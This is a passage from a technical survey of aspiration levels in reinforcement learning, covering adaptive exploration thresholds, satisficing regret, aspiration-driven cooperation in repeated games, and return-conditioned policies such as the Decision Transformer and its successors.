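One test was CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns 1 point per step for up to 200 steps. The overall level was 195. If the agent has been averaging 39 points, β is 0.8. In a state where its best action has an estimated return of 50, the level is 0.8 × 195 + 0.2 × 50 = 166. Every action's estimated return is far below that, so the agent explores. Once its average reaches 195, β is 0 and the level equals the estimate for the best action, so the agent uses what it has learned.

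If results later get worse, β rises and the agent explores again. The level for each state adapts, but ℵ_G stays fixed, so the agent responds to a decline by exploring more instead of lowering its overall standard. But the fixed level can be wrong. If the designer had set it to 400 points in CartPole, where the maximum is 200, β could never have fallen below 0.5 and the agent would never have stopped exploring.

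The formula also has a flaw in tasks that give a steady reward. Tsuboya and colleagues wanted the agent to explore most at the start of an episode. The level exceeds the best estimate by β·(ℵ_G − max *Q*), and β is the same in every state. If the agent can detect that little time is left, max *Q* falls toward the end of the episode, so this gap widens when the agent should explore least. Dima and colleagues pass targets from state to state by a different method, which guarantees that the agent meets the overall goal on average.

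In CartPole, the agent with state-wise levels outperformed two versions of a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, one with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and one without. It improved especially fast in the early episodes. The second test was a maze-like task in which only one of 49 end points had a reward. When that end point was hard to reach, the agent with state-wise levels again outperformed both versions of the standard agent. It averaged 0.8 of the maximum return by the 100,000th episode, while the standard agent with the bonus needed about 200,000 episodes to reach a similar return.

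These results are averages over 100 simulations, but they cover only two small tasks. In both, the overall level was at or near the highest possible return (195 out of 200 in CartPole and 1 out of 1 in the maze). The tests therefore show that a well-informed level can speed up learning, but not how the method performs when the level is far too high or low enough for many policies to meet.

### Guarantees for levels that move

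Most of the guarantees described so far require both the level and the rewards to stay fixed. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, kept *S* fixed but let the arms' average rewards change at unknown times. They proved that a single change rules out constant *S*-regret in general, even if some arm always has an average reward above *S*. If the average rewards stay constant within each of *L* periods, with *L* at least 2, the best possible *S*-regret grows in proportion to *L*·log *T*.

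The agent has to tell whether its chosen arm has really fallen below *S* or has only had a run of bad luck. A longer series of trials gives more chances for a false alarm, so the agent needs more evidence before it switches. If the arm has really fallen, the agent keeps using it while gathering that evidence. The resulting loss is modest because it grows with log *T*, which only doubles between a thousand trials and a million. The loss disappears if one arm is always above *S* and no arm ever drops from above *S* to below it.

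When the level moves and the rewards don't, the agent's old data remain valid, which should make its task easier. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* extends its guarantee of finite regret to a moving level, provided the level always stays between the averages of the best and second-best arms or settles there after a finite time. This is a strict condition, since ensuring it requires knowing where the gap between those averages is. Shinriki and colleagues say the guarantee does not directly cover their own rule for lowering *S*, because the adjusted level need not lie in the gap.

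Tsuboya and colleagues offer simulations but no proof for state-wise levels. The closest proven result, in Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, is for a fixed level in tasks with a finite number of states. The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). According to Zhang and colleagues, *S*-regret can stay constant in these tasks too, if the level is attainable.

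A level that follows the agent's own results, such as one set by the moving-average rule, does not meet the conditions either. If the agent settles on the best arm, the level moves toward that arm's average, which is the upper edge of the gap, and random variation in the rewards repeatedly pushes the level above that edge. If the agent settles on a worse arm, the level moves toward that arm's average instead and may never enter the gap. Michel and colleagues leave open how much an agent could gain by moving its level toward the best arm's average, but note that no such method could keep regret constant in every case.

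## When several agents adapt their thresholds to each other

When several agents learn together, the payoff of each agent's actions can change whenever another agent switches actions. Each agent's aspiration level adjusts to results that depend partly on the other agents' levels.

Game theorists have studied this mostly with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Ann and Ben own petrol stations on opposite sides of a road. Every week, each owner either keeps a high price or cuts it. The table shows their weekly profits in thousands of dollars.

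| | Ben keeps a high price | Ben cuts his price |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps a high price | 3 each | Ann 0, Ben 4 |
| Ann cuts her price | Ann 4, Ben 0 | 1 each |

Whatever Ben does, Ann earns more that week by cutting her price, and the same is true for Ben. But if both cut, they earn 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would earn if neither did. Game theorists call the high price cooperation and the low price defection. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only their own action.

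### Cooperation without a plan

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, studied two players who both follow a simple rule:

1. A player whose last payoff met the aspiration level repeats the same action.
2. A player whose payoff fell short may switch to the other action, and the probability of switching grows with the shortfall.
3. After each round, the level moves slightly toward the latest payoff, as in the moving-average rule.
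4. Once in a while, a random disturbance shifts a player's level up or down.

Karandikar and colleagues proved that both players cooperate most of the time in the long run, provided their aspiration levels move slowly enough and the disturbances are rare enough. Neither player needs to know the payoff table or see what the other does.

Without the disturbances, bad habits could last forever. If Ann and Ben both charge low prices, earn 1 and have aspiration levels of 1, neither has a reason to switch. The same is true if Ann charges a high price, earns nothing and has a level of 0, while Ben earns 4 and has a level of 4. Rare disturbances can disrupt any of these habits, but they are least likely to end mutual cooperation.

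### Two disturbances traced by hand

Suppose the levels move 1% of the way toward the latest profit each week. The probability of switching equals the shortfall, up to a maximum of 30%, as in the simulations in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002).

First, suppose both owners charge low prices and have levels of 1, and a disturbance lifts Ann's level to 1.2. Her profit of 1 is now 0.2 short of her level, so she has a 20% chance of raising her price each week. When she does, she earns nothing and Ben earns 4. She goes back to the low price after about three weeks on average, but by then Ben's level has risen to about 1.1, so a profit of 1 now disappoints both of them.

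The chance that both raise their prices in the same week is only about 1.6%, but their aspiration levels fall slowly, so they get many more tries. If only one of them raises its price, the other earns 4 for a while and becomes harder to satisfy. Eventually they will probably raise their prices together. They then earn 3 each, well above both levels, so they keep their prices high and their levels climb to 3.

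Now suppose both owners charge high prices and have levels of 3, and a disturbance lifts Ann's level to 3.2. She soon cuts her price and earns 4. Ben earns nothing, so he cuts his price too, and both earn 1. This is far below their levels, so each week each owner has a 30% chance of raising the price, and there is a 9% chance that both do. An owner who raises the price alone earns nothing and soon cuts it again.

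With these figures, the price war lasts about 27 weeks on average before both raise their prices in the same week. By then their aspiration levels have typically fallen only to between 2.6 and 2.8, so a profit of 3 satisfies them both and they keep their prices high.

A disturbance can therefore end either habit, but usually only high prices return. The price war would become a habit only if both levels fell nearly to 1 before the owners happened to raise their prices together. With a weekly profit of 1, a level would take about 230 weeks to fall from 3 to 1.2, more than eight times the average length of the price war.

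Cooperation in this example benefits the two owners at the expense of drivers. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) points out that two competing firms could reach a collusive outcome in a similar way, without explicit coordination.

### The speed of adjustment

If the levels moved 20% of the way each week instead of 1%, about ten weeks of low prices would bring a level from 3 to 1.2. The owners would have far less time to return to high prices before they got used to low ones. Ann could also get used to earning nothing while Ben earned 4.

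Karandikar and colleagues did not establish how slowly the levels must adapt for their proof to hold. Napel's simulations used the same kind of rule, with levels that moved 20% of the way each round and a disturbance every 20 rounds on average. In Napel's game, the first player offers either an equal split, which gives both players 2, or an unequal one, which gives the first player 3 and the second 1. The second player can reject the unequal offer, in which case both get nothing.

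The players split equally in about 62% of rounds and unequally in 37%, and they disagreed in only 1.5%. So fast adjustment did little harm in this game. But either player can end a disagreement alone, by making a better offer or accepting the bad one, whereas ending a price war requires both players to switch at the same time. The low rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence about how fast adjustment affects the Prisoner's Dilemma.

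Napel also found that a player earned more by being slow to change their aspiration level and to switch actions. After a disagreement, whoever gives in first usually gets the worse split. But when both players were slow to switch, they disagreed more often and earned less in total. A player whose level adapts quickly can therefore earn less, even when this helps the pair agree.

### Levels that stay fixed

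Bendor and colleagues had studied a similar game four years earlier, but with levels fixed during play. They required only that each level equal the long-run average payoff it led to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can satisfy this condition.

The reason is that a fixed level of 1 locks in low prices. If both owners charge high prices and Ann cuts hers by mistake, Ben earns nothing and cuts his too. Both then earn 1, which meets their level. If both charge low prices and Ann raises hers by mistake, she earns nothing and returns to the low price. So one mistake can end cooperation, but restoring it takes two at the same time. In the 1998 model, a period of high prices raises both levels to 3, so a profit of 1 no longer satisfies them.

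Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, let players adjust their aspiration levels only between long rounds of play. Even with this adjustment, play could settle on some inefficient equilibria as well as on efficient outcomes, depending on the players' initial levels. The random disturbances in this model affected players' choices rather than their levels, which may be why initial levels mattered more than in the 1998 model.

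Michael Macy and Andreas Flache simulated learners with fixed aspiration levels in 2002, and Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts replicated their model in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2008). Like Börgers and Sarin's agent, each player becomes more likely to repeat an action after a success and less likely after a failure. The table shows what happens with the petrol stations' payoffs.

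| Fixed level of both players | Outcomes that satisfy both | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection | Either one without mistakes; mostly defection if players make rare mistakes |
| 2 | Mutual cooperation | Cooperation, if players make no mistakes |
| 3.5 | None | Never settles |

With an aspiration level of 0.5, players who started with a 90% probability of cooperating ended up cooperating in about 70% of runs and defecting in the rest. Even rare mistakes eventually led them to defect, for the same reason as in Bendor and colleagues' model.

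With an aspiration level of 3.5, a player is satisfied only by the payoff of 4, which it gets by defecting against a cooperator, who then gets 0. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* reports a similar pattern in a coordination game. Agents with low levels settled on one action, while agents with high levels kept behaving partly at random, even when their level was no higher than the best payoff.

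A level of 2 is between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so it seems ideal. But it may take an extremely long time to work. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, the average change in *p* is proportional to

(1 − *p*)·[(1 − *p*)² − 3*p*²].

The first term in the square brackets comes from mutual defection, which disappoints both players and makes them more likely to cooperate. The second is the net effect of the other outcomes. The two terms balance when *p* is about 0.37, and the players tend to stay near that value until a lucky run of mutual cooperation moves them away from it.

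In simulations where players changed their probabilities in large steps (a learning rate of 0.5), nearly all were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a learning rate of 1/16, most still had a probability of cooperating near 0.37 after more than two million rounds. The learning rate here controls how fast players change their actions, not their aspiration levels. Slowly adapting aspiration levels helped in the 1998 model because they gave players time to switch actions, so slowing the switching too could remove that advantage.

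Many people learn to cooperate in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, but this is weak evidence that they follow such a rule. Izquierdo and colleagues describe work by Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, who explained the same behaviour by assuming that people learn which strategies work over several rounds. One such strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

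### Other games and more players

A small change to the payoffs can remove the trap that a low fixed level creates. Suppose an owner who cuts the price alone earns 0.5 instead of 4. If both owners charge low prices, have levels of 1, and Ann raises her price by mistake, Ben's profit falls to 0.5. He may then raise his price too, which gives both 3. Bendor and colleagues showed that mutual cooperation is the only lasting outcome if the lone defector earns less than players earn from mutual defection. If the lone defector earns 2, mutual defection can also last, although nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator.

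Games in which the players' interests largely coincide are generally easier. Ray, who co-developed the 1998 model, notes that its result also covers games of coordination and common interest. *Satisficing leads to cooperation in mutual interests games* (1997) found that players whose aspiration levels start high enough very probably reach the outcome best for everyone.

Cooperation is harder to restore when there are more players. If each dissatisfied owner has a 30% chance of raising the price in a given week, two owners do so together in 9% of weeks, but ten owners do so only about once in 170,000 weeks. Bendor and colleagues add that a single defection has less effect on each of the others in a large group, so they are less likely to respond to it. Players also respond less if they give old results as much weight as new ones.

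### Engineered systems

Engineers have used these rules to coordinate devices that cannot see each other's payoffs. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) corrected the 1998 model and extended it to any number of players. It showed that players in coordination games choose an efficient outcome almost all the time if their aspiration levels change slowly enough and disturbances are rare.

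One of their examples is a radio channel that several users share. In each time slot, every user picks a transmission power, and a message gets through only if its sender used more power than anyone else, so if two users tie for the highest power, nobody gets through. Users who follow the aspiration rule avoid such ties most of the time and, in the long run, get through equally often.

*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (Chasparis, 2018) uses aspiration levels to improve a standard learning method. In one game, two agents earn 5 each if both choose A and 4 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chooses A earns 1 and the other earns 3. Against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, A earns 3 on average and B earns 3.5, so ordinary learners may settle on B even though both would earn more if they both chose A.

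In Chasparis's method, every reward makes an agent more likely to repeat its action, but a reward below the aspiration level has a smaller effect. For example, two agents might each earn 5 when both choose A and 4 when both choose B. If they are used to earning 4 and both happen to try A, the reward of 5 has its full effect. If they are used to earning 5 and both try B, the reward of 4 has a reduced effect. This makes it easier for them to move from B to A than to move back. Chasparis proved that when random experiments are rare enough, agents in coordination games spend nearly all their time in the equilibria that are best for everyone.

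The levels in this method move faster than the agents' choices, unlike in the 1998 model, so levels don't always have to move slowly for the outcome to be efficient. But both proofs are for coordination games and don't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player can gain at the other's expense.

Stimpson and Goodrich (2003) adapted the 1998 rule to social dilemmas with many players and actions. According to Crandall and Goodrich, agents that all use this algorithm will probably come close to an efficient outcome in most games where their interests are not directly opposed, provided the designer sets the parameters appropriately.

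### Satisfaction equilibrium

In many engineering problems, a device only has to meet a requirement, such as a minimum connection quality. A satisfaction equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player meets its own requirement. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, a player might do better by switching actions, but it has no reason to look for a better one.

If Ann and Ben both require a profit of 2, the only satisfaction equilibrium is for both to charge high prices, although this is not a Nash equilibrium. If they require only 1, both charging low prices is also a satisfaction equilibrium. If they require 3.5, no satisfaction equilibrium exists.

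Researchers have relaxed the definition for cases like the last one. In a generalised satisfaction equilibrium, some players may be dissatisfied as long as none of them could meet the requirement by changing their own action. With a requirement of 3.5, mutual low prices qualify, because an owner who raised the price alone would earn nothing. Under the 1998 rule, however, a dissatisfied owner would keep switching whether or not a switch could help.

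When there are several satisfaction equilibria, a designer may prefer the one that takes the least effort. For radios that each need a good enough connection, this could be the equilibrium that uses the least power. The concept describes where agents can settle, but they need a separate learning rule to get there, and someone still has to choose the requirements.

### Populations

In a large population where people keep changing partners, the feedback that restores cooperation between two players mostly disappears. If Ann undercuts a different competitor every week, the next one she meets is not one she has already harmed. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999) found that cooperation could persist in a population whose aspiration levels change, but fewer than half of the players cooperated at any time.

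In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector always earns more than the cooperator it meets, so players who copy the more successful strategy spread defection. Players who compare their own payoffs with an aspiration level may give up defection when their payoffs fall below it. Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023) found in *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* that this favours cooperation in this game, to a degree that depends nonlinearly on the aspiration level. In some games, the share of cooperators changed abruptly as the parameters changed, and a population could stay in one state for a long time even if its members occasionally chose at random.

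A large share of agents can be cooperating even when cooperation satisfies none of them. If every agent's aspiration level is out of reach and all agents switch actions equally often, about half the population will be cooperating at any moment simply because of the switching.

The starting aspiration level can matter in populations too. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, simulated players who interacted with their neighbours and whose aspiration levels changed with their payoffs. The results depended on the initial level, and when it was low, cooperators and defectors coexisted stably.

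In *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration-driven learning*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2024) studied players who differ in how much they can contribute and how productive their contributions are. Inequality usually makes cooperation harder because the players influence each other less equally. Over a wide range of inequality, players who learned by comparing their payoffs with an aspiration level cooperated more than players whose learning relied on knowing others' strategies. High aspiration levels were especially helpful when the more productive players could also contribute more.

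## Policies that take a target return as input

In the methods described so far, the aspiration level shapes what an agent learns because it determines which results count as successes. Return conditioning instead sets the level after training. A model first learns from recorded episodes which actions went with which returns. A user then gives it a target return, and it picks the actions that went with that return in the records. The same trained model can therefore have a high aspiration level in one episode and a low one in the next.

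The requested return is a target to match, so exceeding it is also an error. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, give the example of computer opponents that match a player's skill. If a beginner needs an opponent that scores 40 points, one that scores 90 is too strong.

Suppose a courier firm has records of 100 days. Drivers took the river road on 20 of those days, and on 4 of the 20 they delivered exactly 80 parcels on time. They drove through the centre on the other 80 days and delivered 80 on time only once. A model that has learned these frequencies and receives a target of 80 takes the river road with a probability of 4/5, because four of the five days with that return were river-road days. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the rule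 as

π(*a* | *s*, *g*) = β(*a* | *s*) · *P*(*g* | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*g* | *s*).

Here *s* is the state, *g* is the requested return, β is how often the drivers chose action *a*, and the two *P* terms are how often *g* followed that action and how often *g* occurred overall. In the example this gives 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 0.8. The model imitates whichever part of the records ended with the requested return and does not look for the best action.

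*RvS* (2021) distinguishes these policies from goal-conditioned ones, which receive a state to reach instead of a return.

### From commands to sequences

Standard reinforcement learning predicts rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed using them as inputs instead, in commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time".

The program creates its own training examples from its past actions. If it collected 12 points between step 40 and step 90, its action at step 40 becomes an example of how to get 12 points in 50 steps. Every pair of steps provides such an example, so a trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million. Even a poor stretch is useful, because it shows how to earn a low return.

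A user can give the commands, or the program can generate them. Schmidhuber suggests, for example, requesting twice the highest return the program has ever achieved. If its record is 10, it aims for 20, and if it then gets 12, it aims for 24. This rule adapts the target but, unlike the moving-average rule, never lowers it, and the program falls short whenever it fails to double its record.

Schmidhuber also describes a way to turn the target into a threshold. The program can train on commands to get "more than" a certain reward, with the threshold set at half, three-quarters or seven-eighths of the reward it earned. A stretch that earned 12 points then also serves as an example of getting more than 6, 9 or 10.5.

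Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied return conditioning to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. Their model learns from a fixed set of recordings and tries nothing itself, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. It reads an episode as a sequence,

*R*₁, *s*₁, *a*₁, *R*₂, *s*₂, *a*₂, …,

where *R* is the return-to-go, *s* the state and *a* the action, and it predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word.

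In training, *R* is the sum of the rewards that actually followed. In use, nobody knows that sum yet, so a person supplies the first value and the program works out the others:

*R*(*t*+1) = *R*(*t*) − *r*(*t*).

With a target of 100 and a first reward of 30, the agent has 70 left to collect. If the next reward is 20, it has 50 left.

A model trained this way can do much better than the average of its data. In one test by Chen and colleagues, an agent passed through three rooms and got a reward only if it picked up a key in the first and reached the door in the third. Random walks succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random walks, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time when the target return was set to that of a successful run.

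A program that imitated only the successful walks did equally well, at 95.1%, so in this case conditioning only picked out the good examples. Conditioning had a clearer advantage when data were scarce. In the video game Breakout, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, imitating the best tenth of the data scored 29, imitating all of it scored 139, and the Decision Transformer scored 268. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Decision Transformer learned something general even from episodes unlike the one they requested.

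### Why subtraction is not adaptation

The return-to-go changes at every step, but the aspiration level for the episode stays the same, because the rewards collected so far and the return-to-go always add up to the original target. If the target is 100 and the first reward is 30, the return-to-go becomes 70. Under the moving-average rule with an α of 0.2, a result of 30 would instead lower the aspiration level from 100 to 86.

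Return-to-go is the target return minus the rewards collected so far, so a bad start can make it infeasible. Suppose the target is 100 over ten steps, and the reward for each step is at most 15. An agent that has collected only 20 after five steps needs another 80, but it can collect at most 75 in the remaining steps. A return-to-go of 80 therefore never appeared at that stage of an episode in the training data. Overshooting causes a similar problem. An agent that has collected 110 has a return-to-go of −10, which no recorded episode contains if rewards are never negative.

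*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) simulates traffic lights that clear a path for emergency vehicles. A dispatcher sets the target return, and a higher target gives the vehicle more priority but disrupts other traffic more. On grid-shaped road networks, the return-to-go left the range of the training data in fewer than 2% of episodes, even at extreme targets. This could happen more often on larger or irregular networks.

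### Targets that the agent misses

Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated in every task they tested. In the game Seaquest, their model could exceed the return of the best recorded episode when given a target above that return.

Later tests were less favourable. Tanaka and colleagues tracked the return-to-go of a Decision Transformer that controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The return-to-go should end at zero, which means that the agent has collected exactly the return the user requested. Instead, it fell in an almost straight line and ended far below zero for every target they tried, because the robot kept collecting rewards at much the same rate after reaching its target.

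Tanaka and colleagues suspected that the network was hardly using the target. A transformer gives each part of its input a weight, called an attention score, and almost all the weight went to the states rather than the returns-to-go. A correlation between requested and achieved returns can hide this problem, because achieved returns can rise with the target without equaling it.

A target that is rare or absent in the records causes a more basic difficulty. If no recorded episode had the requested return, *P*(*g* | *s*) is zero and the formula is undefined, so the network has to extrapolate. This risk grows when a user requests several returns at once. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the formula to a list of desired returns, one for each goal variable. Each return may be common in the records even if the combination never occurs, and the formula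 has no equivalent of Selten's retreat to a feasible combination.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Even a common return can be a bad target if it depends on chance. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Only the gamble produced any of the recorded 10s, so a model with a target of 10 always gambles. It averages 1, while the safe action would have given it 5. More data would not help, because every recorded 10 would still come from a gamble.

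Gambling is the right choice for an agent that needs a return of 10, as it is for a bird that will starve on a smaller meal. It is a mistake when the user asks for 10 only to mean "do as well as you can".

A target of 5 would solve the problem here, but lowering the target does not always work. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble sometimes returns 1 but averages −2.5. In the data, a third of the episodes that returned 1 came from the gamble. A model given a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, even though the safe action would always meet the target.

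Paster and colleagues argue that most benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because they involve little randomness. They tested a Decision Transformer on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. It won about 57% of games with the target return that worked best, and increasing the training data from 250,000 to 5 million steps made no difference.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of its group. A neural network sorts the episodes into groups based on what the agent did, independently of how chance events turned out. In the example with the safe 5, every gambling episode would be labeled 1, whether it won or lost, and every safe episode would be labeled 5. The highest return the user can sensibly request is then 5, and the model takes the safe action to get it.

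ESPER won 81% of the 2048 games, compared with 70% for a strong conventional method that estimates the value of each action. But it must learn to predict how the environment responds, and Paster and colleagues warn that it may fail where those predictions are poor. Training can also be unstable because it sets two networks against each other.

### When conditioning recovers good behaviour

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how far an agent can fall short of its target on average, given unlimited data. They assume that each reward is between 0 and 1 and that the target falls by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer. The average shortfall is then at most

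ε · (1/α + 2) · *H*²,

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. ε is the largest probability, at any step, that chance changes the outcome of an action. α here is not the speed of adjustment but the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting state, that had the requested return.

With ten steps, an ε of 0.001 and an α of 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the episodes had the requested return (α = 0.01), the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10 anyway. Rare targets are risky because lucky episodes can make up a large share of the few that reached them. If chance plays no part, ε is 0 and the agent meets any target that occurs in the records.

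To get the best possible behaviour, the user must know the best achievable return in order to request it. Choosing a satisficing level just below the best arm's average poses the same difficulty.

The records must also contain complete episodes that reached the target return. Suppose a journey has two legs, and the reward for each is 5 on a fast road and 2 on a slow one. One recorded driver took the fast road first and then the slow one, and another did the opposite, so both had a return of 7. Taking both fast roads would give a return of 10, but no recorded episode had that return. Combining parts of different episodes is called trajectory stitching, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats the lack of it as the central limitation of these models. Methods that estimate the value of each action from what can follow it do not have this problem.

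These policies can also need an impossibly large amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a task with no randomness in which learning the right first choice takes about 10^(*H*/2) recorded episodes, where *H* is the number of steps, or ten billion episodes for a 20-step task.

These conditions are strict, but the approach can succeed in practice because the bound describes the worst case and simulated robots are almost deterministic. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) still lists strong assumptions and reliance on luck as the approach's important limitations.

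### Bringing results closer to requests

Most recent repairs are meant to make the achieved return match the requested one. Tanaka and colleagues changed the network so that it processes the returns-to-go separately and cannot ignore them. The change reduced the average gap between requested and achieved returns by about 45% on simulated robots and 66% on video games. It worked best on varied data. For the four-legged robot, the gap fell from 23.2 to 3.5 points on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. On one set of recordings from a single mediocre policy, it fell only from 36.9 to 36.3.

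*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added a check before each action. Its system, Doctor, generates several candidate actions from targets near the requested return, estimates the return each would lead to, and takes the action whose estimate is closest to the request. If the user requests a return of 60 and the candidates have estimates of 40, 55 and 70, Doctor takes the one with 55.

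At a single decision, the gap between the chosen action's true value and the requested return is at most the gap for the closest candidate plus twice the largest estimation error. If the closest candidate's true value is 5 away from the request and the estimates are off by up to 3, the chosen action's true value is at most 11 away. Small errors can still add up over an episode.

In tests on three simulated robots, removing the check increased the average error from 16.2 to 26.2 on the first, from 10.4 to 12.9 on the second and from 12.0 to 28.6 on the third. Low targets can be hard to meet even with the check. In a maze where an agent earned more the closer it was to its destination, targets of 10, 40 and 80 led to returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

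Doctor's rule can also reduce the effect of luck, because it compares expected returns. With accurate estimates, the safe action is worth 5 and the gamble 1, so a request for 10 leads to the safe action. However, Doctor's training can give positive surprises more weight than negative ones. At nine times the weight, the gamble's estimated value would rise from 1 to 5, and the rule would no longer favor the safe action.

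Pei and colleagues also tested Doctor on simulated medical treatment, where a user could make one trained policy more cautious or aggressive by changing the target. More aggressive treatment improved clinical results but raised the risk of adverse events.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) changes the training instead. Its method, Q-ALIGN DT, raises the target slightly and penalizes the model if the estimated value of its chosen action falls. When the method lowers the target, it penalizes the model if that value rises. This trains the model to choose better actions for higher targets.

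The table compares this method with four others on nine sets of recordings from D4RL, a standard benchmark of simulated robots. Decision ConvFormer is a redesigned Decision Transformer, while QT and QCS push the model toward actions with a high estimated value. An expert policy scores 100. The gap is the root-mean-square difference between requested and achieved scores over a wide range of targets. The last column gives the average score when the aim is simply to score high.

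| Method | Gap from target | Score when aiming high |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 17.9 | 82.2 |
| QT | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 95.2 |

QT and QCS score well but match target returns less closely than the original Decision Transformer, because they choose high-value actions whatever return the user requests. A ranking by score alone would therefore be a poor guide for someone who wants an agent to stop at a moderate return.

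Tanaka and colleagues' network had a gap of 18.6 in the same comparison, only 13% smaller than the Decision Transformer's. Their own tests showed a much larger improvement, but those tests used only targets between the lowest and highest 5% of returns in the training data. Yang and Zhang used the benchmark's whole range, including returns that some sets of recordings hardly contain. How well a method follows its target thus depends heavily on which targets the researchers try.

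Yang and Zhang also trained models on recordings of a running robot, whose reward depended mainly on its speed, and then tried to make it run at particular speeds by changing only the target return. The models had not been trained for this task. On a scale where 0 is perfect, Q-ALIGN DT scored −142 and the Decision Transformer scored −765. The best method trained specifically for the task scored −39.

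A very high target turns both new methods into maximisers. Doctor picks the candidate whose estimate is closest to the target, and if the target exceeds every estimate, that is the candidate with the highest one. Yang and Zhang prove a similar result for Q-ALIGN DT under idealised conditions. A target therefore prevents extreme behaviour only if it is within reach. A user who sets it too high may not notice the change, because the agent still appears to be trying to meet it.

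### Targets that a model predicts

People can choose a sensible target for one familiar task, but not easily for dozens. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) studies a single network that plays 41 Atari games. The original version chose its targets with a formula that favoured high returns in the same way in every game, so it could set targets that nobody had achieved in the game it was playing.

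Tatematsu and Wachi's method takes its targets from recordings of a program learning to play each game, counting the last 10% of the program's episodes as expert play. At each step, the method draws a new target at random, favouring returns that were common in the expert episodes and that the network predicts are likely. The typical score over 39 games rose from 1.35 to 1.73, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. Results improved by more than 10% in 14 games and worsened by more than 10% in 4.

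The targets in this system come from another program's late results, not from a person, though researchers decide which episodes count as expert. If that program never became good at a game, its last episodes would still count as expert play.

Other systems predict the return-to-go instead of subtracting rewards from a total. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes prediction as more practical than choosing and updating the value by hand, and gives ADT and Reinformer as examples. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) uses this approach in a program that decides when to send notifications to users. Its operators choose a quantile, such as the 90th percentile of the returns the model predicts from the history so far. This keeps the return-to-go close to values in the model's training data.

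Predicting the target return also lets the aspiration level adapt again. Suppose the 90th percentile is 100 at the start, and halfway through the agent has collected only 20. Subtraction would leave 80 to collect. But if the 90th percentile of the predicted remaining return is now 40, the model aims for 40, and the implied total drops from 100 to 60. The operator's setting is still the 90th percentile, so it doesn't show that the standard has fallen.

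This is desirable if the operator chose 100 just to ask for good performance, since 40 is a sensible request for an agent that can no longer reach 80. But if the operator needed a total of 100, using the prediction hides a shortfall of 40 that subtraction would have kept visible.

### Language models with a quality score

Developers have used a simpler form of return conditioning for language models. A program scores each training text and labels it with the score. After training, the developer puts the label for a high score before every request, so that the model produces the kind of text that followed that label in training.

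In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues labelled training text good or bad depending on whether its score reached a threshold. They compared five training methods and found that this one best balanced avoiding undesirable text with preserving the model's abilities. It made undesirable text up to ten times rarer. The developers set both the threshold and the label the model is asked for, and users need not know about either.

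Language models steered by a label usually have no return-to-go, which is the reward an agent still has to collect. Chen and colleagues point out that methods for steering text mostly keep the requested category constant, whereas the return-to-go changes as the agent acts. A language model given the label "good" therefore has no running count of how far its answer has met the standard.

Unreliable scores create a version of the luck problem. If the scoring program gives top marks to some confident but false answers, those answers get the same label as correct ones, and a model asked for top marks will imitate both.

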